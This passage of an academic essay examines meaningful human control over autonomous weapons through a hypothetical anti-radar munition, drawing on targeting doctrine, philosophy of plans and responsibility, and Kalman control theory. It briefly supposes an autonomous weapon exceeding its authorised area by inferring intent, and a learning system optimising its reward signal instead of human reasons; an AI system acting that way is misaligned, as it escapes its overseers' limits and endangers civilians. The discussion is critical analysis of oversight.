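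For the officer's munition it probably is, because a radar that survives can be attacked later, but a dead medic cannot be brought back. For a battery defending a town against missiles, each wrongly cancelled shot may let a missile through. A supervisor who would be a valuable check on the munition could therefore endanger the town with the same error rates.

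## Control exercised in advance through plans and settings

If the officer's munition has no data link, or the link would give her too little time to act, she has to exercise all her control before launch. Before activating the weapon, she exercises advance control by settling what it will do, through plans, target profiles, limits and standing commitments. This is an ordinary kind of control. Someone who sets an alarm clock controls when it rings, although she is asleep at the time. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, describes how the crew of some aircraft flick a "consent" switch at the start of a mission, and the electronics then release flares automatically when they detect a threat.

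### What the officer can set

The officer can shape her munition's flight in at least five ways:

| Setting | Her choice | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Target profile | Two types of air-defence radar, out of twelve in the library | Dives on older types that civilians also use |
| Area | A valley of 50 square kilometres | Dives on anything outside it |
| Duration | Three hours, after which the munition destroys itself | A dive tomorrow, when the front has moved |
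| Number of engagements | One | A series of identical mistakes |
| Conditions for aborting | Break off if a second matching signal appears close to the first | A dive when the munition cannot tell the two emitters apart |

The risk of a false match depends on the search area multiplied by the duration. Suppose that a harmless signal matching the profile appears, on average, once per 500 square kilometres per hour. Over 50 square kilometres and three hours, the expected number of such signals is 0.3, so the chance of at least one is $1 - e^{-0.3}$, or about 26%. If she halves both the area and the duration, the chance falls to about 7%. The munition also becomes less likely to find an enemy radar, so she has to accept a lower chance of success in exchange for greater safety.

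A limit on engagements matters most for weapons that can strike repeatedly. If a weapon makes a mistake in 2% of its engagements, and its mistakes are independent, it has about a one-in-three chance of making at least one in 20 engagements. If its mistakes share a cause, such as a faulty library entry, a limit also stops one fault from destroying 20 objects.

The munition can abort only on conditions it can detect, such as the time, its position and the signals around it, so a surrender cannot be one of them. But the officer can sometimes arrange for a surrender to produce something the munition does detect. If her side announces by radio that surrendering crews must switch off their radars, a crew that hears and obeys will be safe, because the munition ignores silent radars.

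### The targeting cycle

Armies make many of these choices through a formal planning process. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, and Ekelhof describe the version that NATO uses. The alliance's political council first sets the goals of a campaign and approves broad sets of targets, such as air defences. Military staff then work through six phases:

1. They turn the commander's goals into specific tasks, such as opening a corridor for aircraft.
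2. They develop targets, which includes checking the intelligence, reviewing each target's legality and ranking the targets by importance.
3. They work out which weapons would have the desired effect and estimate the harm to civilians.
4. The commander approves the targets and assigns them to units.
5. Each unit plans its mission in more detail and carries it out.
6. Staff assess the results, which may lead the commander to revise the goals.

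The phases overlap in practice, and the second can take months. Debates about autonomous weapons focus on the fifth phase, when somebody uses a weapon, but Ekelhof argues that people make many of the critical decisions earlier.

In a post for an ICRC blog, Ekelhof illustrates this with an F-16 pilot who bombs a military compound on a cloudy night. Other people have chosen the compound, checked that it is a lawful target and estimated the risk to civilians. The pilot flies to the right place and presses a switch when the aircraft's computer prompts him, and satellite signals guide the bombs. He probably never sees the compound, and he does not gather intelligence about it or analyse the law. Ekelhof concludes that control is "distributed" among many people, so asking whether the pilot has meaningful control may be the wrong question. She develops the argument in *Moving Beyond Semantics on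 Autonomous Weapons* (2019).

Roorda gives more weight to a single decision, the one to pass the point of no return. Every use of force has such a point, after which nobody can influence its direct effects. For a cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight, it comes some time after launch. For a machine that hunts for tanks by itself, it comes when somebody sends it out, which may be long before it fires. Whoever makes this decision must consider how the weapon is likely to behave, how good the intelligence is, and how the situation might change before the weapon takes effect. If they are not convinced that the effects will be lawful, they should tighten the limits, postpone the attack or cancel it.

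Roorda therefore denies that weapons are ever truly autonomous. He argues that the law requires lawful results but does not require the weapon itself to tell soldiers from civilians. He also notes that, paradoxically, commanders may restrict a sophisticated weapon more than a simple one because they find its behavior harder to predict.

The F-16 case supports this view less than it seems to, because people examined that particular compound before the pilot took off, which nobody did for the radar that the officer's munition finds in the third hour.

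NATO's procedures treat the two situations differently. Roorda explains that planners may approve a set, such as enemy vehicles of a certain type, without studying each member. When troops come across a member that nobody has studied, they must collect more information and obtain approval before attacking it, but the munition does neither. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) similarly object that the "Dutch" approach, which places human control in the planning stage, is largely unhelpful for targets of opportunity and deeply problematic when civilians are in the area.

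Roorda could reply that planners can study a whole class of targets at once. If a survey shows that every matching emitter in the valley belongs to the enemy's air defences, the officer loses little by not knowing which one the munition will hit. This is a good reply as long as the survey remains accurate.

### Plans, ropes and toxins

Michael Bratman's influential 1987 theory of plans addresses how a decision made now can govern what happens later. On his account, a plan settles a question, so that you can stop deliberating and arrange other things around it. If you plan to fly to Boston on Friday, you can book a hotel there and turn down a dinner invitation at home. Plans are usually partial. You can decide to go without deciding what to pack. Plans also resist reconsideration without ruling it out. You would not rethink the trip every hour, but you would rethink it if the airport closed.

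If the officer decides on Monday to launch on Tuesday, she has a plan of this kind. She can settle the details later and call off the launch if the radar's crew surrenders overnight. After the launch, the munition determines the remaining details, such as which radar to hit, but nobody can reconsider the plan.

Ulysses deliberately gave up the power to reconsider. He wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew block their own ears with wax and tie him to the mast. If he begged them to release him, they were to tie him tighter.

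An irrevocable launch resembles the rope that bound Ulysses, because neither can be undone if the person later changes their mind. But Ulysses had a good reason to bind himself, because he expected the song to corrupt his judgement. The officer has no reason to expect her judgement to get worse after launch, and she may well learn something important, such as that the crew has surrendered. Giving up a communication link to the weapon would usually prevent her from replacing her decision with a better informed one.

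Designing a munition to ignore all messages, much as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast, makes sense in one military situation, when the enemy could forge an order to abort. Even then, codes that prove who sent a message would often be a better solution, since they block forged orders and let real ones through. Ulysses's crew also untied him once they had passed the Sirens, and the nearest equivalent for a munition without a communications link is a short time limit.

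Gregory Kavka published a puzzle in 1983 about people who have no way to bind themselves to a plan. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If you have the intention at midnight, you will have the money by tomorrow morning, whether or not you later drink. But you know that by the afternoon you will have no reason to drink, because whether you get the money will already be settled. Kavka concludes that you therefore cannot really intend to drink the toxin. David Gauthier disagreed, arguing that it can be rational to carry out a plan if adopting it and carrying it out leaves you better off than never adopting it would have.

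Kavka rules out tricks such as hiring a hit man to kill you if you do not drink. An irrevocable launch is more drastic, because it leaves the officer with nothing to do in the third hour. She therefore needs no intention about that hour, and the puzzle does not arise for her.

An officer who keeps an abort key and wants to make a threat can face this problem. Kavka described it in 1978, in a paper on the paradoxes of deterrence. A government might be able to prevent a nuclear attack only by intending to retaliate against millions of innocent people. Forming that intention might be right because it would probably prevent the attack, even though retaliating would be wrong. Kavka thought that a rational and morally good leader who understood this would be unable to form the intention, and so might have a duty to try to corrupt herself.

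Anti-radar weapons also deter, since crews who know that one is overhead tend to keep their radars off. Suppose the enemy has put a radar on the roof of a hospital. If the officer can abort the attack, she would do so to save the hospital, and the crew may guess this. If she has no link to the weapon, the threat is credible because nobody has to decide to carry it out.

However, by launching the munition, she has done more than form an intention. An intention to do something terrible harms nobody if the occasion never arises, and if it does arise, she can still change her mind. The launched munition will hit the hospital if the crew switches on the radar. If there is a 10% chance of that, launching gives the hospital a 10% chance of being hit. She would have to justify imposing that risk, and Kavka's defence of the intention does not do so.

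### The drunk driver and the limits of foresight

A man who is too drunk to steer does not control his car when it crashes, but most people hold him responsible because he was sober when he chose to drink. The same reasoning underlies Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition. A strike that an officer can no longer prevent still traces back to her because she controlled the launch.

In 2005 the philosopher Manuel Vargas argued that such tracing often fails because the earlier person could not have foreseen the result. He imagines Jeff, a middle manager who lays off his employees without noticing how callous he is being. Jeff became a jerk on purpose at 15 because he thought it would make him popular with girls. We want to hold him responsible for how he treats his employees, but at 15 he could hardly have foreseen that his new personality would lead him to mistreat staff decades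 later.

John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in 2009 that the boy did not need to foresee so much detail. He could have foreseen that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat people badly, and that is what happened. The officer can likewise foresee that her munition might hit a radar whose crew has surrendered, even if she cannot foresee which crew or when.

This reply works well for limitations that the officer knows about, but it can also credit her with control she lacks. Suppose that an aid agency has bought an old military radar to track storms, and the munition destroys it. The officer could have foreseen that "something harmless might match the profile", but that description fits almost any mistake. Her foresight gives her control only if it is specific enough to guide her choice of settings. If she knew that agencies in the region buy old military radars, she could remove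 those types from the profile, but if she knew only that something unexpected might happen, she could do little except shorten the flight or cancel the launch.

Another reply is that tracing is unnecessary. Matt King argues that the drunk driver is responsible for taking an unreasonable risk, much like any other reckless person, so we can assess him without treating the crash as something he controlled. On this view, whether an officer is reckless depends on how carefully they checked the area before launching, regardless of whether the munition hits an enemy radar or the aid agency.

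Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, offer a third reply, based on a weaker kind of responsibility. They distinguish being to blame for a harm from being answerable for it, which means that others may demand reasons from you. They argue that someone whose role is to guard against a type of harm is answerable for it even if she did everything right and could not have foreseen the particular case, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. So the officer might owe the aid agency an explanation without deserving any blame. But being answerable does not give her any more control, since she can owe an explanation for something that no sensible precaution would have prevented.

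### Stale plans

Even a well-informed plan becomes less reliable with time. If a target's status changes at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance that it has changed at least once after $t$ hours is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda t}.$$

If changes occur at a rate of 0.1 per hour, the chance of at least one is about 5% after half an hour and 45% after six hours. An officer who will accept a 10% risk of a change can allow about 63 minutes.

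Those minutes are counted from when somebody last checked the target, which may be well before the launch. If the survey is three hours old at launch, even a half-hour flight leaves about a 30% chance of a change. Ekelhof reports that planners treat developing targets as continuous work because the targets and their surroundings keep changing.

A target can change quickly, as in the ICRC's example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers. Suppose such trips last an hour on average, and the bus then carries only civilians for nine hours on average. If a scout sees soldiers on board, the chance that the bus is carrying only civilians half an hour later is about 38%. After six hours the scout's report is no longer useful, because the chance is about 90%, the same as for a bus nobody has watched.

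In August 2026, the ICRC proposed limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. This would exclude the bus, which becomes a target only through its use, and objects that qualify only because of their location or intended purpose. Earlier drafts from the Geneva group had contained this limit, but the July draft did not.

This would be a sensible rule, but it covers only one way a plan can become outdated. A military radar may be very unlikely to become a civilian object, but its crew may surrender and civilians may take shelter beside it. If these changes are independent, their rates add up. For example, if the radar becomes a civilian object at a rate of 0.001 per hour, the crew surrenders at a rate of 0.02, and civilians arrive at a rate of 0.08, the total rate is 0.101 per hour. The chance that at least one of these things has happened after six hours is then about 45%. The officer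 would still need a short flight, or an area that civilians are unlikely to enter.

### Advance control directives

In *Meaningful human command*, Devitt (2023) proposes that commanders set out their advance decisions in a formal "advance control directive". She models it on the directives in which patients record which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. A commander's directive would describe the weapon and the conditions it suits, the missions the commander authorises, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, the relevant law, and who is responsible for what.

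Before signing, the commander would work through simulated missions with lawyers, engineers and other experts. The simulations would slow down systems that act too fast for people to follow, such as cyber defences, and speed up those that do almost nothing for weeks, such as underwater surveillance craft, so that the commander could judge their behaviour at a human pace. Devitt also borrows the medical idea of informed consent. A patient's agreement to a treatment may be invalid if it was based on misleading information. Similarly, a commander who receives only some of the relevant facts has not really authorised what follows.

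Devitt acknowledges plenty of evidence that medical directives often make little difference to the outcomes that matter. Circumstances change quickly near the end of life, and few advance conversations are detailed enough to cover what happens. She thinks militaries should take this evidence seriously, but suggests that directives might work better for machines, because people can restrict a machine to a few functions and it will not later depart from what they have authorised.

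Restricting the machine helps, but its inability to depart from the directive may make things worse, because the main trouble with medical directives is that patients fail to foresee their circumstances. A doctor who finds that a directive does not fit can ask the family what the patient would have wanted, but the officer's munition would carry out her directive even in a case she had never imagined. The comparison is also weak because a patient decides what others may do to her own body, while a commander decides what will happen to other people.

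Devitt thinks that if the use of an autonomous weapon is justified at all, a directive should set out the justification so that others can examine it. She does not claim that a directive would make an unacceptable weapon acceptable.

### Command instead of control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose talking about human command instead of human control. They argue that close supervision defeats the purpose of an autonomous machine and depends on radio links that an enemy can jam. Many Western armies already practise "mission command", in which a commander explains what she wants to achieve and why, and leaves her subordinates to work out how. Hepworth and colleagues would treat machines similarly. Devitt's directives specify in advance what a machine may do in various scenarios, whereas this proposal relies more on the machine's ability to interpret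 the commander's intent.

Hepworth and colleagues' main illustration is a fictional rescue. A commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital in a robotic vehicle and tells it to notify her, with a recommendation, if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour of 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message does not get through, so the vehicle takes the detour without a reply. The commander approves when she finds out. They regard this as mission command working as it should.

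It was probably the right decision, because stopping might have killed the patient. But the same flexibility would be alarming in a weapon. If the officer's munition found no radar in its area and could not reach her, it might infer that she wanted the air corridor open and search a little beyond the boundary, where her survey did not extend. Carrying on is often safer for a rescue vehicle that loses contact, but a weapon should usually break off. A commander can give a weapon some freedom in how it achieves her purpose, but she keeps advance control only if it treats her limits on targets, area and time as fixed.

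### Learning from earlier missions

Baum and colleagues describe "anticipatory oversight" for AI agents in general, not for weapons. Their example is an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour. Checking every message would defeat the point of having it, so its user sets an agenda in advance. The agenda covers the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it should weigh, and when it must hand a decision back to her. She later reviews what it did and revises the agenda.

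The review can reveal problems that no single action shows. The secretary might have a good reason for declining each meeting, but after a week the user might notice that most of the people it turned away were students she was supposed to supervise. She could then change the agenda and apologise to the students.

An army can learn from its munitions in this way too, and the sixth phase of NATO's cycle is partly for this. But the officer cannot apologise to the people her munition killed while she was learning which settings to use. Most of the learning would therefore have to come from simulations and tests, which include only the situations that somebody thought of. A munition without a communications link also cannot return a decision to her, so it would need a fixed rule, such as breaking off the attack, for situations that nobody foresaw.

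Baum and colleagues also warn that agendas and reviews can turn into "oversight theatre", in which people complete the paperwork without affecting what the system does. They think users should not deploy a high-risk system until it can respond to an agenda and people can inspect and revise the results.

Governments disagree about how much advance control is enough. On 4 September 2026, shortly before the Geneva group adopted its report, Türkiye said it understood the report's section on human judgement and control to allow autonomous functions within "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", including for navigation and self-protection, according to a United Nations transcript. It added that the text should not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

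Türkiye is right that control does not have to be constant, but its wording sets no limit on how broad the parameters may be. An officer who authorised attacks on any radar in the country for a week would have authorised mission parameters in advance, although she could have known little about what she was authorising.

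## Control in engineering: controllability, observability and feedback

Control theory is the mathematical theory of how commands and corrections determine what a machine does. Engineers apply it to cars, aircraft and chemical reactors as well as weapons. It makes parts of the dispute about weapons exact, but it treats the machine's purpose as given.

Suppose that the officer's munition has a data link and that she can steer it. The theory describes her situation in four terms:

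- The *state* is the smallest set of numbers that someone would need at one moment, together with later commands, to predict what the munition will do. Here it is velocity and position.
- An *input* is a quantity that she can change, such as a steering command.
- An *output* is a quantity that she can measure, such as the position on her map display.
- The *reference value* is the value that she wants the state or output to have, such as the coordinates of a radar.

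In open-loop control, the inputs do not depend on the output. A toaster set for two minutes heats for two minutes however brown the bread gets. In closed-loop control, or feedback, a controller measures the output, compares it with the reference value and corrects the difference, as a thermostat does. Without a data link, the officer's control over the munition is open-loop, because the officer cannot respond to anything that happens after launch. But the munition contains a closed loop, because its seeker keeps correcting its course as it dives on a signal.

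### Steering the munition and knowing where it is

In *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960), Kalman calls a state *controllable* if some series of inputs would take the system from that state to a chosen resting state in a finite time. A system is completely controllable if all its states are. Gilbert (1963) quotes another definition, in which inputs can take the system from any starting state to any desired one. The two definitions are equivalent for the example below. A system is completely *observable* if someone could work out its whole state from its outputs over a finite time.

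Imagine that the munition moves along a straight line. Its state $x$ consists of its velocity and its position, in that order, and each command $u$ changes the velocity:

$$x(k+1) = A\,x(k) + B\,u(k), \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

At each step the command adds to the velocity, and the old velocity adds to the position. If the munition starts at rest at position zero, then after two commands its velocity is $u(0) + u(1)$ and its position is $u(0)$. To move it 100 metres and stop it there, the officer sends $+100$ and then $-100$. She can reach any other combination of velocity and position by choosing two suitable commands.

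Kalman's test gives this answer without anyone having to find the commands. The first column of the matrix below is the direction in which a command pushes the state immediately, and the second is the direction in which it has pushed one step later:

$$\begin{pmatrix} B & AB \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent columns it has. Here the rank is 2, the same as the number of state variables, so the munition is completely controllable. For a system with $n$ state variables, the matrix is $(B, AB, \ldots, A^{n-1}B)$, and it must have rank $n$ for the system to be completely controllable.

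The test for observability works similarly. If the officer's display shows only velocity, the output is $Cx$ with $C = (1 \;\; 0)$, and the test stacks what she sees now on what the present state will make her see one step later:

$$\begin{pmatrix} C \\ CA \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The rank is 1, because the second row adds nothing to the first. Two munitions flying five kilometres apart at the same speed would always give her identical readings. She could work out the position of hers by adding up its velocities over time, but only if she knew where it had started. A display that showed only position would be enough, since she could calculate velocity from the change in position over time.

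So she can have a munition that would go anywhere she sent it, if only she knew where it was.

These tests give only a yes-or-no answer, and a system that passes can still be hard to control in practice. Suppose each command can change the munition's velocity by at most one metre per second, and each step lasts one second. The munition can still go anywhere, but moving 100 metres and stopping now takes 20 steps instead of two. If a patrol reports that an ambulance has parked beside the target and the munition will strike in ten seconds, it may still hit the ambulance even though it is completely controllable.

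Limits on the commands do more harm in unstable systems. Kalman notes that they can leave such a system unable to recover from some states. For example, if an error doubles at every step and each command can remove at most 1 from it, an error of 0.9 can be reduced to 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and then zero. An error of 1.1 can't be corrected, because it grows to 1.2, 1.4 and 1.8 even when every command removes the full 1.

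### A state that no command touches

Now add a third state variable, the class of object that the munition's seeker has selected, written as 1 for an air-defence radar and 0 for a weather radar. The seeker has chosen it, and the steering commands do not affect it:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \begin{pmatrix} B & AB & A^2B \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

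The row of zeros means that no series of commands can change the third variable. The rank is 2 out of 3, so the system is no longer completely controllable. The officer can still steer as precisely as before, but she cannot change what the munition treats as its target.

*Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) defines an uncontrollable group of state variables as one that neither the inputs nor the other variables affect. The condition on the other variables matters for weapons. The row of zeros describes a seeker that has already selected its target. If the seeker is still selecting among nearby emitters, steering the munition into another valley may change which one it selects, and the officer regains some control through the munition's position.

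Kalman proves that any linear system divides into four parts, according to whether the inputs can affect them and whether the outputs reveal them. All four can occur in the officer's munition:

| | The display reveals it | The display does not reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| **Her commands affect it** | Position, on a map display | Position, if she sees only velocity |
| **Her commands do not affect it** | Object class, if the display shows it | Object class, if the display does not show it |

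An officer in the lower left box can see her munition select a weather radar but cannot do anything about it, unless she can steer the munition into empty ground. An officer in the lower right box does not even find out that her munition has selected the radar.

Kalman's main result implies that if engineers start a linear system from rest, feed it commands and record its outputs, the records identify only the part of the system that is both controllable and observable. A munition could therefore pass every steering trial, and the trials would provide no evidence about how its seeker chooses targets. Engineers would have to test that separately, by changing the emitters instead of the commands.

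### Corrections that arrive late

The time budget for a human veto concerned a single decision, but steering takes many corrections, and each one depends on a measurement that may already be out of date. Let $x(k)$ now be the munition's distance from its proper course, and suppose that at every step the officer corrects by one and a half times the error she sees. If she sees the current error, then

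$$x(k+1) = x(k) - 1.5\,x(k) = -0.5\,x(k).$$

She overshoots each time, but by half as much as before, so the munition settles on its course. If her picture is one step old, the rule becomes

$$x(k+1) = x(k) - 1.5\,x(k-1),$$

and the same corrections send the munition further and further away. The table starts with an error of 80 metres, which in the delayed cases was also 80 metres one step earlier:

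| Step | No delay, correcting by 1.5 | One step of delay, correcting by 1.5 | One step of delay, correcting by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | −40 | −40 | 40 |
| 2 | 20 | −160 | 0 |
| 3 | −10 | −100 | −20 |
| 4 | 5 | 140 | −20 |
| 5 | −2.5 | 290 | −10 |

At step 1 the munition is 40 metres off target on the other side, but the officer still sees the original 80-metre error and pushes it further the same way. To find the long-run behaviour, we look for solutions of the form $z^k$, which gives $z^2 - z + 1.5 = 0$. Both roots have size $\sqrt{1.5} \approx 1.22$, so the swings grow by about 22% per step on average.

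The last column shows that a gentler hand copes with the same delay. With a delay of $d$ steps, the munition settles only if the officer corrects by less than

$$2 \sin\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2(2d+1)}\right)$$

times the error she sees. The limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with one step of delay and about 0.15 with ten. An operator on a slow link therefore has to choose between correcting timidly and making things worse. Her connection works, her picture is accurate for the moment it shows, and the munition passes both of Kalman's tests, but she still can't keep it on course by reacting firmly to what she sees. Better control would come from predicting where the munition is now, or from leaving the fine steering to a fast loop on board.

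Besides delay, feedback has the drawback that an error must occur before it can be corrected. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, illustrate this with a cow. A centre in its brain triggers heat production when its blood cools, but nerves in its skin can detect cold air and start the response before the blood cools. Conant and Ashby call the first kind of regulation primitive and inferior. An army that revises its target library after each wrongful strike relies on this first kind, so its corrections come only after people have died. Surveying an area before launch is closer to the skin's early response to cold air.

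### Having enough responses

Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, the general study of control in animals and machines, is best known for the law of requisite variety. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives it as

$$V(E) \ge V(D) - V(R) - K.$$

$V$ is variety, which we can measure in bits. $D$ stands for the disturbances, $R$ for the regulator's responses, $E$ for the outcomes that matter, and $K$ for the variety the system absorbs passively. A regulator is meant to keep $V(E)$ small.

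Suppose that eight situations could arise around a target, each calling for a different response, and that the officer can send only "continue" or "abort". The situations have 3 bits of variety and her commands have 1 bit, so if nothing else absorbs the variation, the variety of outcomes $V(E)$ is at least $3 - 1 = 2$ bits. That means at least four different outcomes, although she wanted the same one in every situation.

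A simple abort key can be enough even in a complicated war. The law assumes that giving the same response to two different disturbances leads to different outcomes, but "abort" is the right response to a surrender, a ceasefire and an ambulance beside the radar. If every situation calls for one of two responses, two commands are enough, provided that the officer can tell which situation she is in.

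Passive absorption also weakens the law. A clinic in a deep cellar survives many different mistakes without anyone responding to them. Principia Cybernetica Web gives the example of a bacterium, which can do little except increase or decrease its random movements but still finds food and avoids poisons in a complex environment.

The law also sets only a minimum requirement for control. An officer who can give a hundred different commands has plenty of variety, but if her screen shows only "radar matched", she cannot tell which command is right.

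### Does a good regulator need a model?

The title of Conant and Ashby's paper suggests that nobody can control a system without a model of it. If so, effective control of a weapon would seem to require something like epistemic control. What they prove is narrower. They call a regulator optimal if it makes the outcomes as predictable as possible, measured by the entropy

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z) \log p(z),$$

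which is zero when the same outcome always occurs.

If a regulator sometimes responds to the same state of the system in two ways, with different outcomes, it is not optimal, because it could make the outcomes more predictable by choosing the response that leads to the likelier outcome more often. Any responses that an optimal regulator mixes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it could use just one of them without loss. The simplest optimal regulator thus has one fixed response to each state of the system. Conant and Ashby call this mapping from states to responses a model.

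Conant and Ashby acknowledge that other regulators can do equally well without being models, though they call these "unnecessarily complex". Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the proof does not strictly establish what Conant and Ashby's title claims.

A mapping from states to responses is also a very limited kind of model. An operator who pushes a button whenever a light goes on has one, since she has a fixed response to "on" and another to "off", but she has no idea what she is attacking. The mapping can even be constant if one response suits every state. Low entropy means only that outcomes are predictable, so a munition that hit the same hospital every time would have zero entropy.

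Virgo and colleagues offer a replacement that starts from a "good set" of states, such as those in which a room is between 19 and 25 °C. An agent is a good regulator if, from a suitable starting state, it and its surroundings stay in the good set forever. They prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them consistently. However, these beliefs may be trivial, and they depend on the observer's interpretation as much as on the agent.

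A machine can therefore regulate well without anyone, including the machine, understanding much. According to Virgo and colleagues, an observer, such as the robot's designer, imposes the good set. They do not expect it to be a physical property of the system, because it concerns what *should* happen.

### Where the reference value comes from

Controllability resembles causal control, and observability resembles epistemic control, but neither match is exact. Controllability requires more than causal control, since an officer who can only launch her munition affects what happens but cannot bring about every outcome she might want. Observability requires less than epistemic control, because it is enough that someone *could* work out the state from the outputs. This is closer to the wording the Geneva group adopted, under which a weapon's effects "can be understood". The state also contains only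 the variables the engineer included, so if none represents surrender, the munition can be both controllable and observable while its operator does not know whether the crew has surrendered.

The theory has no counterpart to normative control. Kalman's controllers work towards a "desired state", which for simplicity he sets to zero at all times. Engineers can make zero correspond to any location, such as a radar or a clinic. The matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ do not contain this choice, so the rank tests give the same results in both cases. They would also give the same results if an enemy had captured the data link and was sending the commands. Kalman's "optimal" regulator is optimal only by a measure of error that someone has to choose, and a measure based only on distance from the aim point leaves out harm to the people there.

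A weapon can be perfectly controllable in the engineering sense without being under normative control. For example, a munition might have sensors that reveal its whole state, and some command could steer it anywhere. An onboard computer steers it to coordinates that a planner entered a week earlier, but the crew at those coordinates surrenders. A series of inputs that would spare them exists, which is all that controllability requires, but nobody is in a position to send it. The munition lands within a metre of the coordinates, which are its reference value, and better engineering would only make it more accurate.

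Within limits, a weapon can also respond to human reasons without being fully controllable. Suppose nobody can steer a munition after launch, but it breaks off its attack if it detects a radio message of surrender, because the officer wanted it to and chose that setting. The munition is uncontrollable in flight, but in this respect its behaviour responds to her reasons. Similarly, a munition that cannot attack anything near a hospital is less controllable than one that can, because no command will make it strike there, but this restriction may bring its behaviour closer to the reasons that matter.

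But the setting the officer chose before launch was an input. If an engineer defines the system broadly enough to include that choice, the munition's response to surrender becomes something the officer could control before launch. If no choice by anyone, at any stage, could have affected how the weapon behaves, it is like the fleet of faultless machines that nobody controls. So I think normative control requires some way for human judgement to affect the weapon's behaviour, but not steering in flight or complete controllability.

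### Driver models and layers of oversight

Several researchers have tried to connect the engineers' vocabulary with the philosophers'. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio started from the psychologist John Michon's 1985 model of driving. It divides driving into three levels: strategic planning, such as choosing a destination; tactical manoeuvring, such as overtaking; and operational control, such as braking. Each level constrains the one below. On this model, a person controls a vehicle to the extent that it responds to her plans, manoeuvres or operations.

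By that standard, the officer controls her munition strategically, while the munition handles the tactics and operations. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio find the standard too easy to meet, because people would count as in control even when a machine carries out their very general plans by processes they do not understand. They also object that it applies equally to human and artificial controllers, although only humans can be responsible. Their scale of proximal and distal reasons adds levels above Michon's, from which the reference value comes, so we can ask whose value it is.

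A framework for "comprehensive human oversight", which its designers tried out on the Dutch military's existing procedures, puts the engineer's feedback loop inside two larger layers. The socio-technical layer contains the people who work with the weapon, and the governance layer contains the institutions that supervise them. Each layer has tasks before, during and after the weapon's use:

| Layer | Before use | During use | After use |
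|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Set roles and rules for supervision | No process found | Review what happened, with power to impose sanctions |
| Socio-technical | Learn the weapon's limits and set control measures | Supervise the weapon | Account for what it did |
| Technical | Receive the right goals and inputs | Compare output with goal and correct | Leave records that people can inspect |

The framework's designers found no process by which an institution oversees a weapon while soldiers are using it. The officer's original munition has no link, so she cannot supervise it in flight, which leaves a second gap below the institutional one. For three hours, the only working part of the middle column is the munition's own feedback loop, which corrects its course towards a goal that no one can revise.

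The outer layers are also feedback loops, but they are slow. A review may take months to change a target library, and by then the army may have launched hundreds more munitions with the old one. Commanders who respond to every incident with sweeping new rules before the last set has taken effect may overcorrect, much as the officer did with her delayed display.

More recent work comes mainly from research on driving. Calvert, a transport researcher at Delft, argues in his review *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2025) that the concept still gives engineers too little explicit guidance. He criticises one framework for autonomous weapons for considering hardly anyone but the operator, although designers, regulators and others also influence what a weapon does. For automated cars, he and his colleagues have extended the scale of reasons to include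 the vehicle and the traffic around it. They have also built a model to score how far each person involved can exert meaningful control.

A score could help an inspector find the weak point, such as a driver with full responsibility and no training. But adding scores together would be risky if a designer's high score for knowledge could offset a driver's low one, since the designer is not in the car.

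Calvert also describes two ways human control can improve over time. Designers and regulators can deliberately change the system, and drivers and vehicles can get better through experience. He assumes that a vehicle using AI will learn to follow human reasons more closely as it learns to perform better. I doubt this is safe to assume for a weapon. A learning system gets better at whatever its training signal rewards, and if that signal is the number of radars destroyed, a munition could get better at destroying radars without becoming any more likely to spare a crew that has surrendered.

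## Which combination of the three senses makes control morally substantive

Human control over a weapon is morally substantive if it serves the purposes people want it for. Someone must be able to prevent a wrongful strike because it would be wrongful, and a strike that goes ahead must reflect someone's judgement that it should. Control may meet neither condition even if the munition lands within a metre of its coordinates or an operator presses a button for every shot.

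Each of the three senses can be present or absent, which makes eight combinations. Causal and epistemic control connect a weapon to a particular person, so the first two columns describe the person in the example. The third column shows whether the weapon responds to the human reasons that matter in the example, whoever has them.

| Causal | Epistemic | Normative | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | An officer follows her munition's flight, hears from patrols near the radar, and can call off the attack |
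| Yes | Yes | No | An officer knows that her munition cannot detect a surrender, launches it anyway, and the crew surrenders |
| Yes | No | Yes | A recruit fires whenever a lamp lights up, and planners light it only after checking the target |
| Yes | No | No | The same recruit fires whenever the lamp lights up, but a faulty sensor now controls it |
| No | Yes | Yes | A sailor with a disconnected abort key watches a well-supervised gun whose rules she knows by heart |
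| No | Yes | No | An engineer realises that a munition in flight will hit a weather radar, but can't reach anyone who could stop it |
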